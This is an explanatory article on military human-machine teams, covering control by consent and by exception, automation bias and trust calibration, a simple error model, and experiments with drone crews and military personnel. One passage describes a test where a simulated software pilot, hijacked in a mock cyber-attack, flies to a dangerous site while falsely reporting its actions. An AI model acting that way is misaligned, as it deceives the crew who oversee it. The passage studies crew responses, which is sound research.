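# Human-machine teams in war: over-trust, misreading and the strains of drone warfare

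## Military human-machine teams and the terms used to describe them

A military human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more partly automated systems that share a task, such as guarding an airfield, choosing targets or flying a drone. Such teams existed before current artificial intelligence. In the 1980s, warship crews were already working from computer displays of air traffic. Armed forces are now building many more of these teams. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December 2026 on US plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. Human-machine teams can fail in ways that testing only the crew or only the machine would not reveal.

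A hypothetical case shows the main varieties of human-machine team. Three soldiers are guarding an airfield at night when their radar picks up an approaching aircraft. The aircraft does not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft (identification friend or foe, or IFF), and the software marks it hostile. The soldiers have perhaps fifteen seconds to decide what to do. The aircraft may be hostile, or it may be a friendly one whose radio reply has failed.

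What the soldiers have to do in those seconds depends on the system they are using. With an automated air-defence weapon, the missile is ready and they either approve the shot or stop it. A decision-support system, such as the US military's target-finding software Maven, recommends a target, an identification or a plan for a person to accept or reject. If the mark comes from a system like this, nothing fires until somebody orders a separate weapon to fire. With more time, the soldiers might ask the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft (a drone that people fly from a distance, such as the Predator) to go and look. Or they might launch a partly autonomous drone, or a group of them, at the intruder. An operator then picks out the intruding aircraft on a screen, and software steers the drone for the last stretch.

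| Team | What senses | Who or what decides | What acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated air-defence weapon | Radar and IFF equipment | Software classifies the aircraft and selects it as a target; the crew approves or vetoes | The launcher, on the crew's order or without one |
| Decision-support system | Many sensors and databases | Software recommends; a person accepts or rejects | A separate weapon with its own crew |
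| Remotely piloted aircraft | Cameras and other sensors on the aircraft | The crew and its commanders | The aircraft, on the crew's command |
| Partly autonomous drone or group of drones | The drone's own camera and other sensors | An operator chooses the target or the area; software handles the approach and sometimes the final choice | The drone |

(To say that software "decides" means only that its output sets off the next step without anyone's approval.)

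These types of team are not sharply divided. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions (drones that circle until a target appears) that strike in the final stage without human approval. Bode adds that people usually do approve such weapons' strikes. Decision-support software is even harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that assigns targets to weapons already does the selecting that official definitions attribute to the weapon itself. That seems right, at least once someone connects the software's output directly to a launcher, since a recommendation can then trigger a shot without any change to the software.

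### Control by consent and control by exception

Much in the airfield case depends on what happens if the soldiers do nothing. Under control by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves, so it won't fire while the soldiers hesitate. Under control by exception, it acts unless a person stops it in time, so it will launch a missile if they hesitate too long.

The two arrangements are levels 5 and 6 on a ten-level scale of automation that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank proposed. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reproduces the scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At level 10 it acts without regard to the human.

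Debates about weapons more often use the terms of a decision loop. In Bode's account, people *in the loop* authorise each release of force, while people *on the loop* supervise a system that can detect and fire by itself, and may have only a limited time to veto its actions. People *off the loop* neither take part nor supervise. Control by consent therefore corresponds to "in the loop" and control by exception to "on the loop".

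Official terms fit this scheme less neatly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons and "on the loop" to its "operator-supervised" ones. But the Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, according to the definition in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), whereas Bode reserves the term for systems off the loop, so people who agree on the facts about a weapon can still disagree about whether it is autonomous. The US categories also depend on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. A launcher can therefore change category when its crew changes a setting.

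Control by exception is most common in air defence because missiles may arrive too fast, or too many at once, for people to approve each response separately. In wording that it replaced in 2023, the US Department of Defense allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons for the local defence of bases and crewed vehicles or ships against time-critical or saturation attacks, but not with people as the selected targets. Cummings (2006) writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that crews of the Patriot missile system, which shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, had only ten seconds to use their veto.

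The experiments do not settle whether control by consent is safer than control by exception. Mitchell and colleagues describe two by Ruff and colleagues, in which people supervised small numbers of simulated drones. In the earlier one, people performed better and understood events better under control by consent. In the later one, the two settings gave equal results, apparently because people under control by exception kept carrying out the machine's plan by hand before it could act. Shortening the time for a veto raised their workload and worsened their performance. Mitchell and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with one person supervising four simulated drones. Control by exception scored best on several measures, but it also produced more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. Which setting is better depends on how much weight those cases are given, and most commanders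 would give them a great deal.

Human consent can also become a formality. Bode objects to treating "in the loop" as a safeguard because a person placed at the very end of the process, with seconds to decide and little information beyond the machine's output, may only appear to be in control.

US doctrine nonetheless points towards management by exception. Revised targeting principles from April 2026 describe an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive on autonomous weapons contains no such rule; it calls for "appropriate levels of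 human judgment over the use of force".

### Trust, bias and awareness

Trust partly determines whether the soldiers at the airfield accept the hostile mark. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This attitude does not always match reliance, which is a behaviour, so counting accepted recommendations does not measure trust. A soldier who doubts the mark may let it stand because there is no time to check it. Another may trust an automated aid completely but be too busy to switch it on.

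Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's reliability in the conditions at hand. Suppose the airfield software identifies ballistic missiles very well and low-flying aircraft badly. A crew with calibrated trust acts at once on a missile alert but looks for a second source for an aircraft alert. Lee and See call trust above the system's real capability *overtrust*, and trust below it *distrust*. They use *resolution* to describe how closely trust follows changes in capability. If enemy jamming reduces the software's correct marks from 99 in 100 to 70 in 100 and the soldiers' trust barely falls, their resolution is poor, even if their trust was about right on average.

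Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. One form is following wrong advice. Cummings reports that in a 1999 laboratory experiment by Skitka and colleagues, 39 of 40 people followed incorrect computer directives even though contrary evidence was available and they could have checked. The other form is missing a problem that the machine did not flag. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

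Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting machine advice that deserves to be followed. Lee and See, who use the broader term *disuse*, give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Refusing advice does not prove aversion, since a crew should ignore bad advice, and complying does not prove trust. Mitchell and colleagues could not tell why the operators in Ruff's experiment kept acting ahead of the machine. The operators may not have been evaluating its recommendations properly, or they may not have trusted it. These explanations are nearly opposite, but the recording would show the same early button press in either case.

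To judge a machine's advice, an operator also needs situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. The controllers believed that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing away. Cummings writes that their display did not show the rate at which its altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings from different moments and work out the trend themselves during combat.

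### What "unpredictable" means here

A team is unpredictable, in the sense that matters here, when nobody can infer its behaviour from tests of the person and the machine separately. A little arithmetic shows where the inference goes wrong. Say that the airfield software wrongly marks 1 friendly aircraft in 20 as hostile, and that soldiers working without the software recognise 9 in 10 of those same aircraft as friendly. Multiply the two failure rates, 1/20 by 1/10, and the team should wrongly accept a hostile mark for only 1 friendly aircraft in 200. But the multiplication assumes that soldiers judge just as well beside the software as they did without it. If a hostile mark on the screen makes them search less, or see a threat in an ambiguous track, the true figure could lie anywhere up to 1 in 20, and neither test contains the information needed to find it. (It could even be worse, if the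 software's presence leads soldiers to misjudge aircraft that it had marked correctly.)

In the drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, one version of the decision support predicted when the operator would become overloaded and suggested ways to relieve the load. The researchers expected it to help, but it produced the worst performance of the four versions they tried. The display of coming events led people to rearrange the schedules of all four drones at once when they should have dealt with the next few minutes. Checking the software's forecasts would not have revealed the problem, because it lay in how people responded to them.

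A human-machine interaction failure differs from a malfunction. A launcher with a faulty circuit fails its own test, and a technician can find the fault with no crew present. In Cummings's account, the investigation of the *Vincennes* shootdown found nothing wrong with the ship's software or hardware. US policy has long distinguished the two. The 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists human-machine interaction failures and malfunctions as separate causes of failure. A single accident can involve both. On the *Royal Majesty*, a fault started the trouble, which continued for a day because the crew relied on the faulty system.

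"Unpredictable" does not mean random here, since Mitchell and colleagues found their surprising result by testing people and software together. In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, James Ryseff (2024) of the research institute RAND argues that the Pentagon should judge AI models by what the combined team needs, because some teams do worse at a task than the algorithm would alone.

### Why armed forces want these teams, and the word "teammate"

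Armed forces accept these risks for several reasons. Software can sort more sensor data than any staff could read, and can shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Drones can stay up longer than a pilot could and can observe places where a crewed aircraft might not survive. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a guide from the British defence institute RUSI, lists awareness in such areas among the main aims, along with cheaper forces that commanders can risk losing. Machines can also take over the most dangerous work, such as the reconnaissance, obstacle breaching and mine clearing that Ryseff mentions. Another motive, according to Bode, is that Japan, Britain and many other countries struggle to recruit and keep soldiers.

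Writers disagree about whether the machine in such a team is a "teammate". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, see machines shifting from tools to teammates. But they answer only "yes and no" to whether machines meet several principles of mission command, under which a commander states the purpose and leaves the method to subordinates. The principles they discuss include mutual trust. Ryseff puts "teammates" in quotation marks and insists that humans remain the dominant partner, because an algorithm might locate a battalion of enemy vehicles without understanding why their commander put them there.

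Ryseff's reason may weaken as the software improves, but accountability is a more durable one. Bode notes that the institutions of justice need people they can hold responsible, and a court-martial can try a soldier who fires on a friendly aircraft but not the launcher.

Bode also objects to the opposite word, "tool", which she finds underneath much US and British writing about teams. She argues, in effect, that a tool leaves its user's judgement unchanged, while these systems change how people decide. Peter Layton's RUSI commentary, *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, goes further and treats the team as a new actor in war with a collective way of thinking. One can accept Bode's point without accepting Layton's. An experiment can show that people decide differently beside a machine, but it is a much larger claim that the pair thinks collectively, and Layton's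 main examples, from Ukraine and Gaza, are compatible with people simply relying on software.

The choice of word may also have practical effects. Lee and See review many studies in which people respond socially to technology, much as they would to human collaborators. If that holds for soldiers, calling a launcher a teammate could raise their trust in it without making it more reliable.

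## How reliability, trust and checking affect one another

Soldiers learn most of what they know about a machine by watching it work. Suppose the airfield crew spends six months with software that marks aircraft correctly nearly every time. At first the soldiers check every hostile mark against a second source. The checks take effort and almost always confirm the mark, so the soldiers start to check less often. They then miss some of the software's rare mistakes, which makes it look more reliable than it is and gives them even less reason to check. They also lose practice at identifying aircraft themselves. When the software fails seriously, they are slow to notice and poorly prepared to take over.

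Lee and See's account of trust covers the early part of this loop. They argue that people base trust on information about how well a machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. An airfield crew has plenty of information about performance but often little about how the machine works or what it was built for. If the software has marked aircraft correctly for six months in clear weather, the crew still has little basis for predicting how well it will do in fog, unless they know how it distinguishes one aircraft from another.

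Lee and See also point out that trust affects what a person later learns. An operator who distrusts a machine won't use it, and so never sees the evidence that might have changed their mind. Similarly, if soldiers trust a machine and don't check a mark, they may never find out that it was wrong. They will probably learn of a friendly aircraft shot down by mistake, but they may not learn that a drone the software marked as friendly was hostile and took photographs as it flew past.

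### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) covers the later part of the loop, in which skill fades. This influential paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not automate. These usually include taking over when the automation fails.

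Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not maintain. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may handle the process like a novice. He may also be unable to tell whether a fault or his own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. By the time he takes over, something has already gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual.

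Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over quickly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. An air-defence crew with fifteen seconds is in a much worse position than her plant operators.

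Monitoring is also harder than it sounds. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance from 1950 to argue that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively to a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Some automation also hides a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

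Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to a perfectly alert operator. If engineers installed a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, then the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and that seems a fair description of what a soldier faces when asked to approve a target that software picked by combining data from dozens of sensors.

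She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest spending on training the people who supervise them. She also suspected that the automation of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An army could face the same problem once the soldiers who learned to recognise aircraft without software retire.

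*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how fast a soldier's skills would fade. It also includes a counterexample to the loop, an automated plant where the night shift switched to manual control whenever management was absent. Some people evidently dislike being reduced to monitoring a machine, and will keep their skills up even against orders.

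### Experiments on monitoring and checking

The drop in monitoring can appear within half an hour. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

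After about 20 minutes under automation, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one with variable reliability. Checking can therefore decline without months of good service, and it probably declines long before any skill does. The result also complicates the idea that accuracy increases trust and trust reduces checking, because some of the constant routines were consistently poor. The consistency of the machine's behaviour may have mattered as much as its quality.

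When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. Participants with three tasks still had the ability to spot failures, but they were apparently spending their attention on the tasks that weren't automated, which is reasonable when the automation seems predictable.

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of the research, found that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. From 890 papers, Lyell and Coiera kept 40 in which automation helped with a task and errors resulted. In single tasks, the bias typically appeared where people were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and where the machine's answer was difficult to check. An analyst deciding whether a vehicle on one video feed is a rocket launcher has a task of that kind. Lyell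 and Coiera suggest that the bias depends on how much mental effort a decision demands, and not only on whether people are juggling several tasks. The evidence is patchy, though, as only six of the 40 papers came from health care and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

Medicine supplies some of the more direct evidence on checking, because a prescriber can look a drug up. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed with the help of alert software. When the software correctly flagged mistakes, prescribing errors fell dramatically. When it stayed silent about a mistake or raised a false alarm, students often went along with it. The researchers expected interruptions and harder cases to make this worse, but neither had any effect. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification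 of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, then examined how much people consulted the drug references. They consulted them less when they had the software, and when the software was wrong, less checking went with more errors. (Weaker prescribers may both check less and make more mistakes, so the second finding doesn't prove that the missing checks caused the errors.)

People can still do better with the machine than without it. In an experiment described in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people with an automated aid responded correctly to 88.67% of events, compared with 83.68% for people without one. But the aid itself was right 88% of the time, so the people using it added almost nothing to the overall score.

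*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not remove it. Most of this work used simulators, factory-style tasks or prescriptions. Researchers only later used survey experiments to ask people directly about military advice.

### A simple model of team error

A small formula shows how accuracy and checking combine. Let *r* be the machine's accuracy, the share of its advice that is right. Let *v* be the share of advice that the crew checks, *c* the chance that a check catches an error when there is one, and *f* the chance that a check wrongly overturns correct advice. Then

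Team error = (1 − r)(1 − vc) + rvf

The first term counts wrong advice that the team accepts because nobody checked it or the check missed the error. The second counts correct advice that somebody checked and mistakenly rejected.

The values below are invented. A check catches 70% of errors (*c* = 0.7) and overturns 5% of correct advice (*f* = 0.05).

| Situation | Accuracy *r* | Share checked *v* | Team error | Machine errors that pass |
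| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early software, careful crew | 0.90 | 0.9 | 7.8% | 37% |
| Improved software, relaxed crew | 0.98 | 0.3 | 3.1% | 79% |
| Conditions change, crew still relaxed | 0.70 | 0.3 | 24.8% | 79% |
| Conditions change, crew careful | 0.70 | 0.9 | 14.3% | 37% |

Of 1,000 marks from the early software, 100 are wrong. The careful crew checks 90 of these and catches 63, so 37 pass. The crew also checks 810 of the 900 correct marks and wrongly overturns about 40, bringing the total to roughly 78 mistakes. Even a crew that checks nine marks in ten lets through more than a third of the machine's errors, which fits the warning in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, that a human in the loop cannot prevent all errors.

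Team error falls by more than half with the improved software and the relaxed crew. But the software now makes 20 errors in 1,000, and the crew catches only about four of them. If no one discovers the other 16, the software will look 99.6% accurate to its users.

Conditions then change. The weather or aircraft may differ from those the software was trained on (a distribution shift), or an enemy may have learned how to fool it. The software's accuracy drops to 70%. The relaxed crew now gets about one case in four wrong, while a careful crew would get about one in seven wrong.

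The relaxed crew might not notice the drop in accuracy for some time. Out of 1,000 marks it catches 63 errors, as many as the careful crew caught when the software was 90% accurate. A commander who counted only the errors caught would conclude that the software was back to its early standard. The number of errors caught per check gives a much better warning, because it was 7% for the careful crew (63 in 900 checks) and is 21% for the relaxed crew (63 in 300).

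#### When checking less is reasonable

The formula gives no reason to blame the crew for checking less after the software improved. If they had kept checking 90% of marks, team error would have been 5.2% instead of 3.1%. On average each check prevents (1 − *r*)*c* errors and causes *rf* new ones, and the two are equal when *r* = *c*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 93% with these values. Above that accuracy, checks introduce more mistakes than they remove, so the improved software, with an error rate of 2%, would do better alone than with either level of checking.

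*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reports that teams of people and AI tend to perform worse than the AI alone on judgement tasks. It is a single-author preprint that summarises other people's analyses, so it deserves limited weight. The formula shows one way this could happen, since people sometimes overrule a machine that was right.

Some mistakes in war are worse than others. At 98% accuracy, checking is worthwhile if letting a machine error through is more than 3.5 times as bad as the crew overturning a correct mark. Firing on an airliner might well be that much worse. But overturning a correct hostile mark could let a missile reach the base, so checking everything is not necessarily the cautious policy.

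The better checking rate also depends on how often conditions are bad. If the crew had to choose one rate and keep it, checking 30% of marks rather than 90% would lower the error rate by 2.1 percentage points in good conditions and raise it by 10.5 points in bad ones. Counting all mistakes equally, checking 90% would be better only if conditions were bad more than one-sixth of the time. Checking 30% may therefore be sensible for most of a deployment. The crew's main difficulty is noticing when conditions worsen and then checking more, an ability Lee and See call resolution.

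#### What the formula leaves out

The formula optimistically assumes that the quality of a check does not depend on the quality of the machine. Fog that makes a camera image hard for the software to interpret also makes it hard for a soldier looking at the same picture, so *c* may fall when *r* falls. The software may also give no sign of trouble. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable medical system may continue to make confident predictions in an unfamiliar case, and a busy clinician may not question them.

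Time pressure is also missing. Soldiers with only fifteen seconds may want to check but lack the time, in which case *v* does not reflect their trust. A rushed check probably also catches fewer errors and overturns more correct advice.

The model also leaves out learning and forgetting. Bainbridge's argument implies that *c* will decline in a crew that rarely checks. If it fell from 0.7 to 0.5 (another invented value), a crew that noticed the change in conditions and immediately returned to checking 90% of marks would get 19.7% of cases wrong, rather than 14.3%. Real crews may also change their habits after a bad experience, perhaps too much, and they differ from one another. In a review of how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley found individual differences large enough to make reliance hard to predict.

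The model is too pessimistic because it assumes that the relaxed crew picks marks to check at random, when experienced soldiers would presumably pick the ones that look odd. Choosing marks this way helps only when the machine's errors look odd to a person. If the crew's 300 checks included 15 of the improved software's 20 errors, for example, the crew would catch about ten errors instead of four.

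### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

The formula also treats the crew as a single checker, but members of a drone crew divide the work and have to share information. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) brings together three experiments on replacing one crew member with a machine. Three-member crews flew a simulated drone and photographed targets, communicating only by text. A navigator supplied the route, a pilot flew the aircraft, and a photographer asked for the right height and speed and reported whether each picture was good.

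In the first experiment every pilot was human, but in 10 of the 20 crews the researchers told the other two members that the pilot was a machine. That belief alone changed how people worked together. Those crews liked their pilot more, felt less workload and offered the pilot more suggestions, but they were less efficient at getting good photographs and interacted less while planning.

The second experiment compared 30 crews. In ten, the pilot was software with limited language ability, which misinterpreted ambiguous messages and sometimes malfunctioned as a result. In another ten, the pilot was an ordinary participant. In the last ten, the pilot was a member of the research team who followed a script for asking crewmates for information at the right moments.

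To measure coordination, Demir and colleagues recorded whether each crew member sent a message in each minute of a 40-minute mission (1 for yes, 0 for no), which gave three strings of 40 digits. They then looked for moments when the patterns in all three strings recurred together, and calculated what share of those recurrences belonged to longer repeated sequences. They call this share *determinism*. A crew whose pattern of messages never repeats scores 0%, and one whose pattern repeats perfectly scores 100%. The measure does not take into account what the messages said.

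Crews with the software pilot were rigid by this measure. One example crew scored 52%, partly because all three members were silent for stretches. An example crew with an ordinary human pilot scored 34%, which Demir and colleagues describe as unstable. A crew with the scripted pilot scored 47%, which they call *metastable*, meaning that its coordination has some regular pattern but can depart from it when events require. The crews with scripted pilots outperformed both the rigid and the unstable crews. These percentages describe single crews rather than averages, and they don't mark fixed boundaries, since an ordinary all-human crew in the first experiment scored 46%.

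Demir and colleagues trace the rigidity to passivity. The software pilot could ask for what it needed but did not anticipate what its crewmates needed. Its passivity spread to the rest of the crew, and crews with a software pilot volunteered and requested less information than all-human crews did. This explanation is persuasive, but it is less clear that metastable timing caused the better performance. The scripted pilots were also following a good procedure for getting information, which could have improved both the timing and the photographs. The participants were students, and software with a better command of language might not make its crewmates so passive.

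The third experiment tested how crews responded to failures. In each of 20 crews, two participants worked with a trained experimenter who imitated the software pilot over ten missions. Sometimes a display lost information, or the pilot failed to understand or anticipate something. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly to a site known to be dangerous while falsely reporting that it was doing something else.

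Demir and colleagues conclude that more flexible crews overcame more of these failures, but the two crews they show in detail had similar scores, 48% for the successful one and 54% for the poor one, and at one point they describe the successful crew as the more rigid. The two crews differed more clearly in their messages. Members of the successful crew wrote to one another more often during every failure and overcame all of them, including the cyber-attack. The other crew talked through the display failure and solved it, but when the pilot itself went wrong, the navigator took no part in the exchange. During the cyber-attack, that crew's photographer either did not anticipate what the others needed to know or never noticed that anything was wrong.

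## What experiments show about over-trust and distrust

The crews in the drone simulator dealt with a machine much as they would with a colleague, but software more often gives a soldier a single recommendation to accept or reject. Several experiments since 2022 have tested that choice, and their results seem to conflict. Some participants followed bad advice from a machine, others were warier of a machine's advice than of a person's, and in one study the advice made no measurable difference. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the experiments asked people to do and what the researchers counted as a mistake.

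### Advice on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest of these experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and said whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, which they could tell from the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

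In most rounds, a supposed team member then offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right or wrong, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to automation bias among people who know a little about AI. They compare it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand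 a subject.

The measurement doesn't fully support that reading, because it counts every change of answer, whether a participant dropped a wrong answer for the AI's right one or the reverse. The curve therefore shows which participants were most willing to listen to the AI, but they may not be the ones it misled most often. Some separate evidence suggests that AI background helps. Among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

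The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The unadjusted rates show a similar rise and fall, so the shape is probably real, but the 16% figure is much less certain than the other two.

Participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, where guessing would average 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to defer to an extensively tested adviser. Deferring was unlikely to help in this experiment, because the advice was right only about half the time, but participants had no way of knowing that. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

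#### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. This time they separated right advice from wrong. They looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture.

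Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for civilians (143 of 1,592). Kahn and colleagues classed 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians' as rejections of correct advice, a difference that chance could easily explain.

They also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, and estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, about twice the raw figures. The estimates are higher mainly because the model uses only trials in which the advice was wrong, while the raw percentages also include trials with right advice, in which nobody could have made this mistake. If half of the 516 cadet trials had wrong advice, the cadets' 20 mistakes come to 7.8% of those trials. The same calculation for civilians gives 18.0%.

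The 45% is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to have kept every easier trial with AI advice. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and AI advice came up in 44% of all rounds, which would give about 519 easier trials with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis.

If so, many of the "rejections" were agreements. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, and then heard the same from the AI, had nothing to change but would count as having rejected correct advice. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' trials, and 229 of those count as rejections. Cadets answered 77% of practice rounds correctly. At that rate, their first answer would have matched the correct advice about 199 times, leaving 30 or so real rejections. The practice rounds were easier, so the true number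 of rejections is probably higher, but it is unlikely to be close to 229. This undermines the paper's conclusion that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

Even real rejections may not show distrust. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, participants may keep an answer simply because they are confident in it.

#### Does the comparison hold?

The finding about wrong advice survives this problem. But it is less clear that military education explains why cadets did better.

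The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison partly by arguing that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of recognising a tail, but three years of using chatbots could change how readily a person accepts a machine's answer. They also argue that the average person's knowledge of AI has probably not changed much, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

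A bigger concern is that cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the matched civilians. The civilians may have found the task difficult or may not have been trying very hard (cadets got a little course credit for completing the survey). Either way, people who are unsure of their first answer have less reason to stick to it.

The cadets' advantage remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill poorly. If every civilian had guessed, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of 0.22, close to the actual 0.25. The model is therefore adjusting mostly for luck, and some of the difference in skill could still appear as a difference in automation bias. The samples also differ in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57% of them were women, compared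 with 28% of the cadets. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

The cadets' response to the description of the adviser is better evidence of calibrated trust. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The matched civilians barely responded to either description. More cadets than civilians agreed that AI is exciting, but cadets were also more likely to worry about its dangers and to doubt that it is more accurate than people. This fits calibrated trust, although cadets who just read the instructions more carefully would have shown the same sensitivity to testing.

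### Decisions to strike or shoot

In experiments where participants identify pictures of aircraft, they don't have to think about killing someone by mistake. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to an actual targeting decision. They built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

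Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians or their property. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap, though the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, states only that explanation reduces algorithm aversion. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky adds that this is one study with clear limitations.

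The experiment is valuable evidence because the participants were military personnel and the decision resembled one that armed forces now make. It counts against the common assumption that people in the military will approve whatever the software recommends. But its main comparison is between two sources of information, which limits what it can show about over-trust. If participants approved 80% of unjustified strikes when officers recommended them and 70% when software did, they would be warier of the software but still approve far too many strikes on its advice.

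A lower approval rate is not necessarily a fault, because a strike with high collateral damage may not deserve approval, whoever recommends it. The participants may have been right to hesitate over the software's recommendations and too quick to believe the officers. In that case, an explanation that raised approval of the software's recommendations to the officers' level would make decisions worse.

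Paul Lushenko's 2025 experiment measured attitudes towards trust in AI within the US military. It was a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge descriptions whose features the researcher varies at random to isolate the effect of each one. Kahn and colleagues cite it, along with earlier work on cadets, as showing that these military samples trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Such views are consistent with the hesitation of the Israeli participants. But judging a description is different from relying on a system, since an officer can favour strict oversight and then fail to provide it when faced with a screen full of recommendations.

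#### Labels that made no detectable difference

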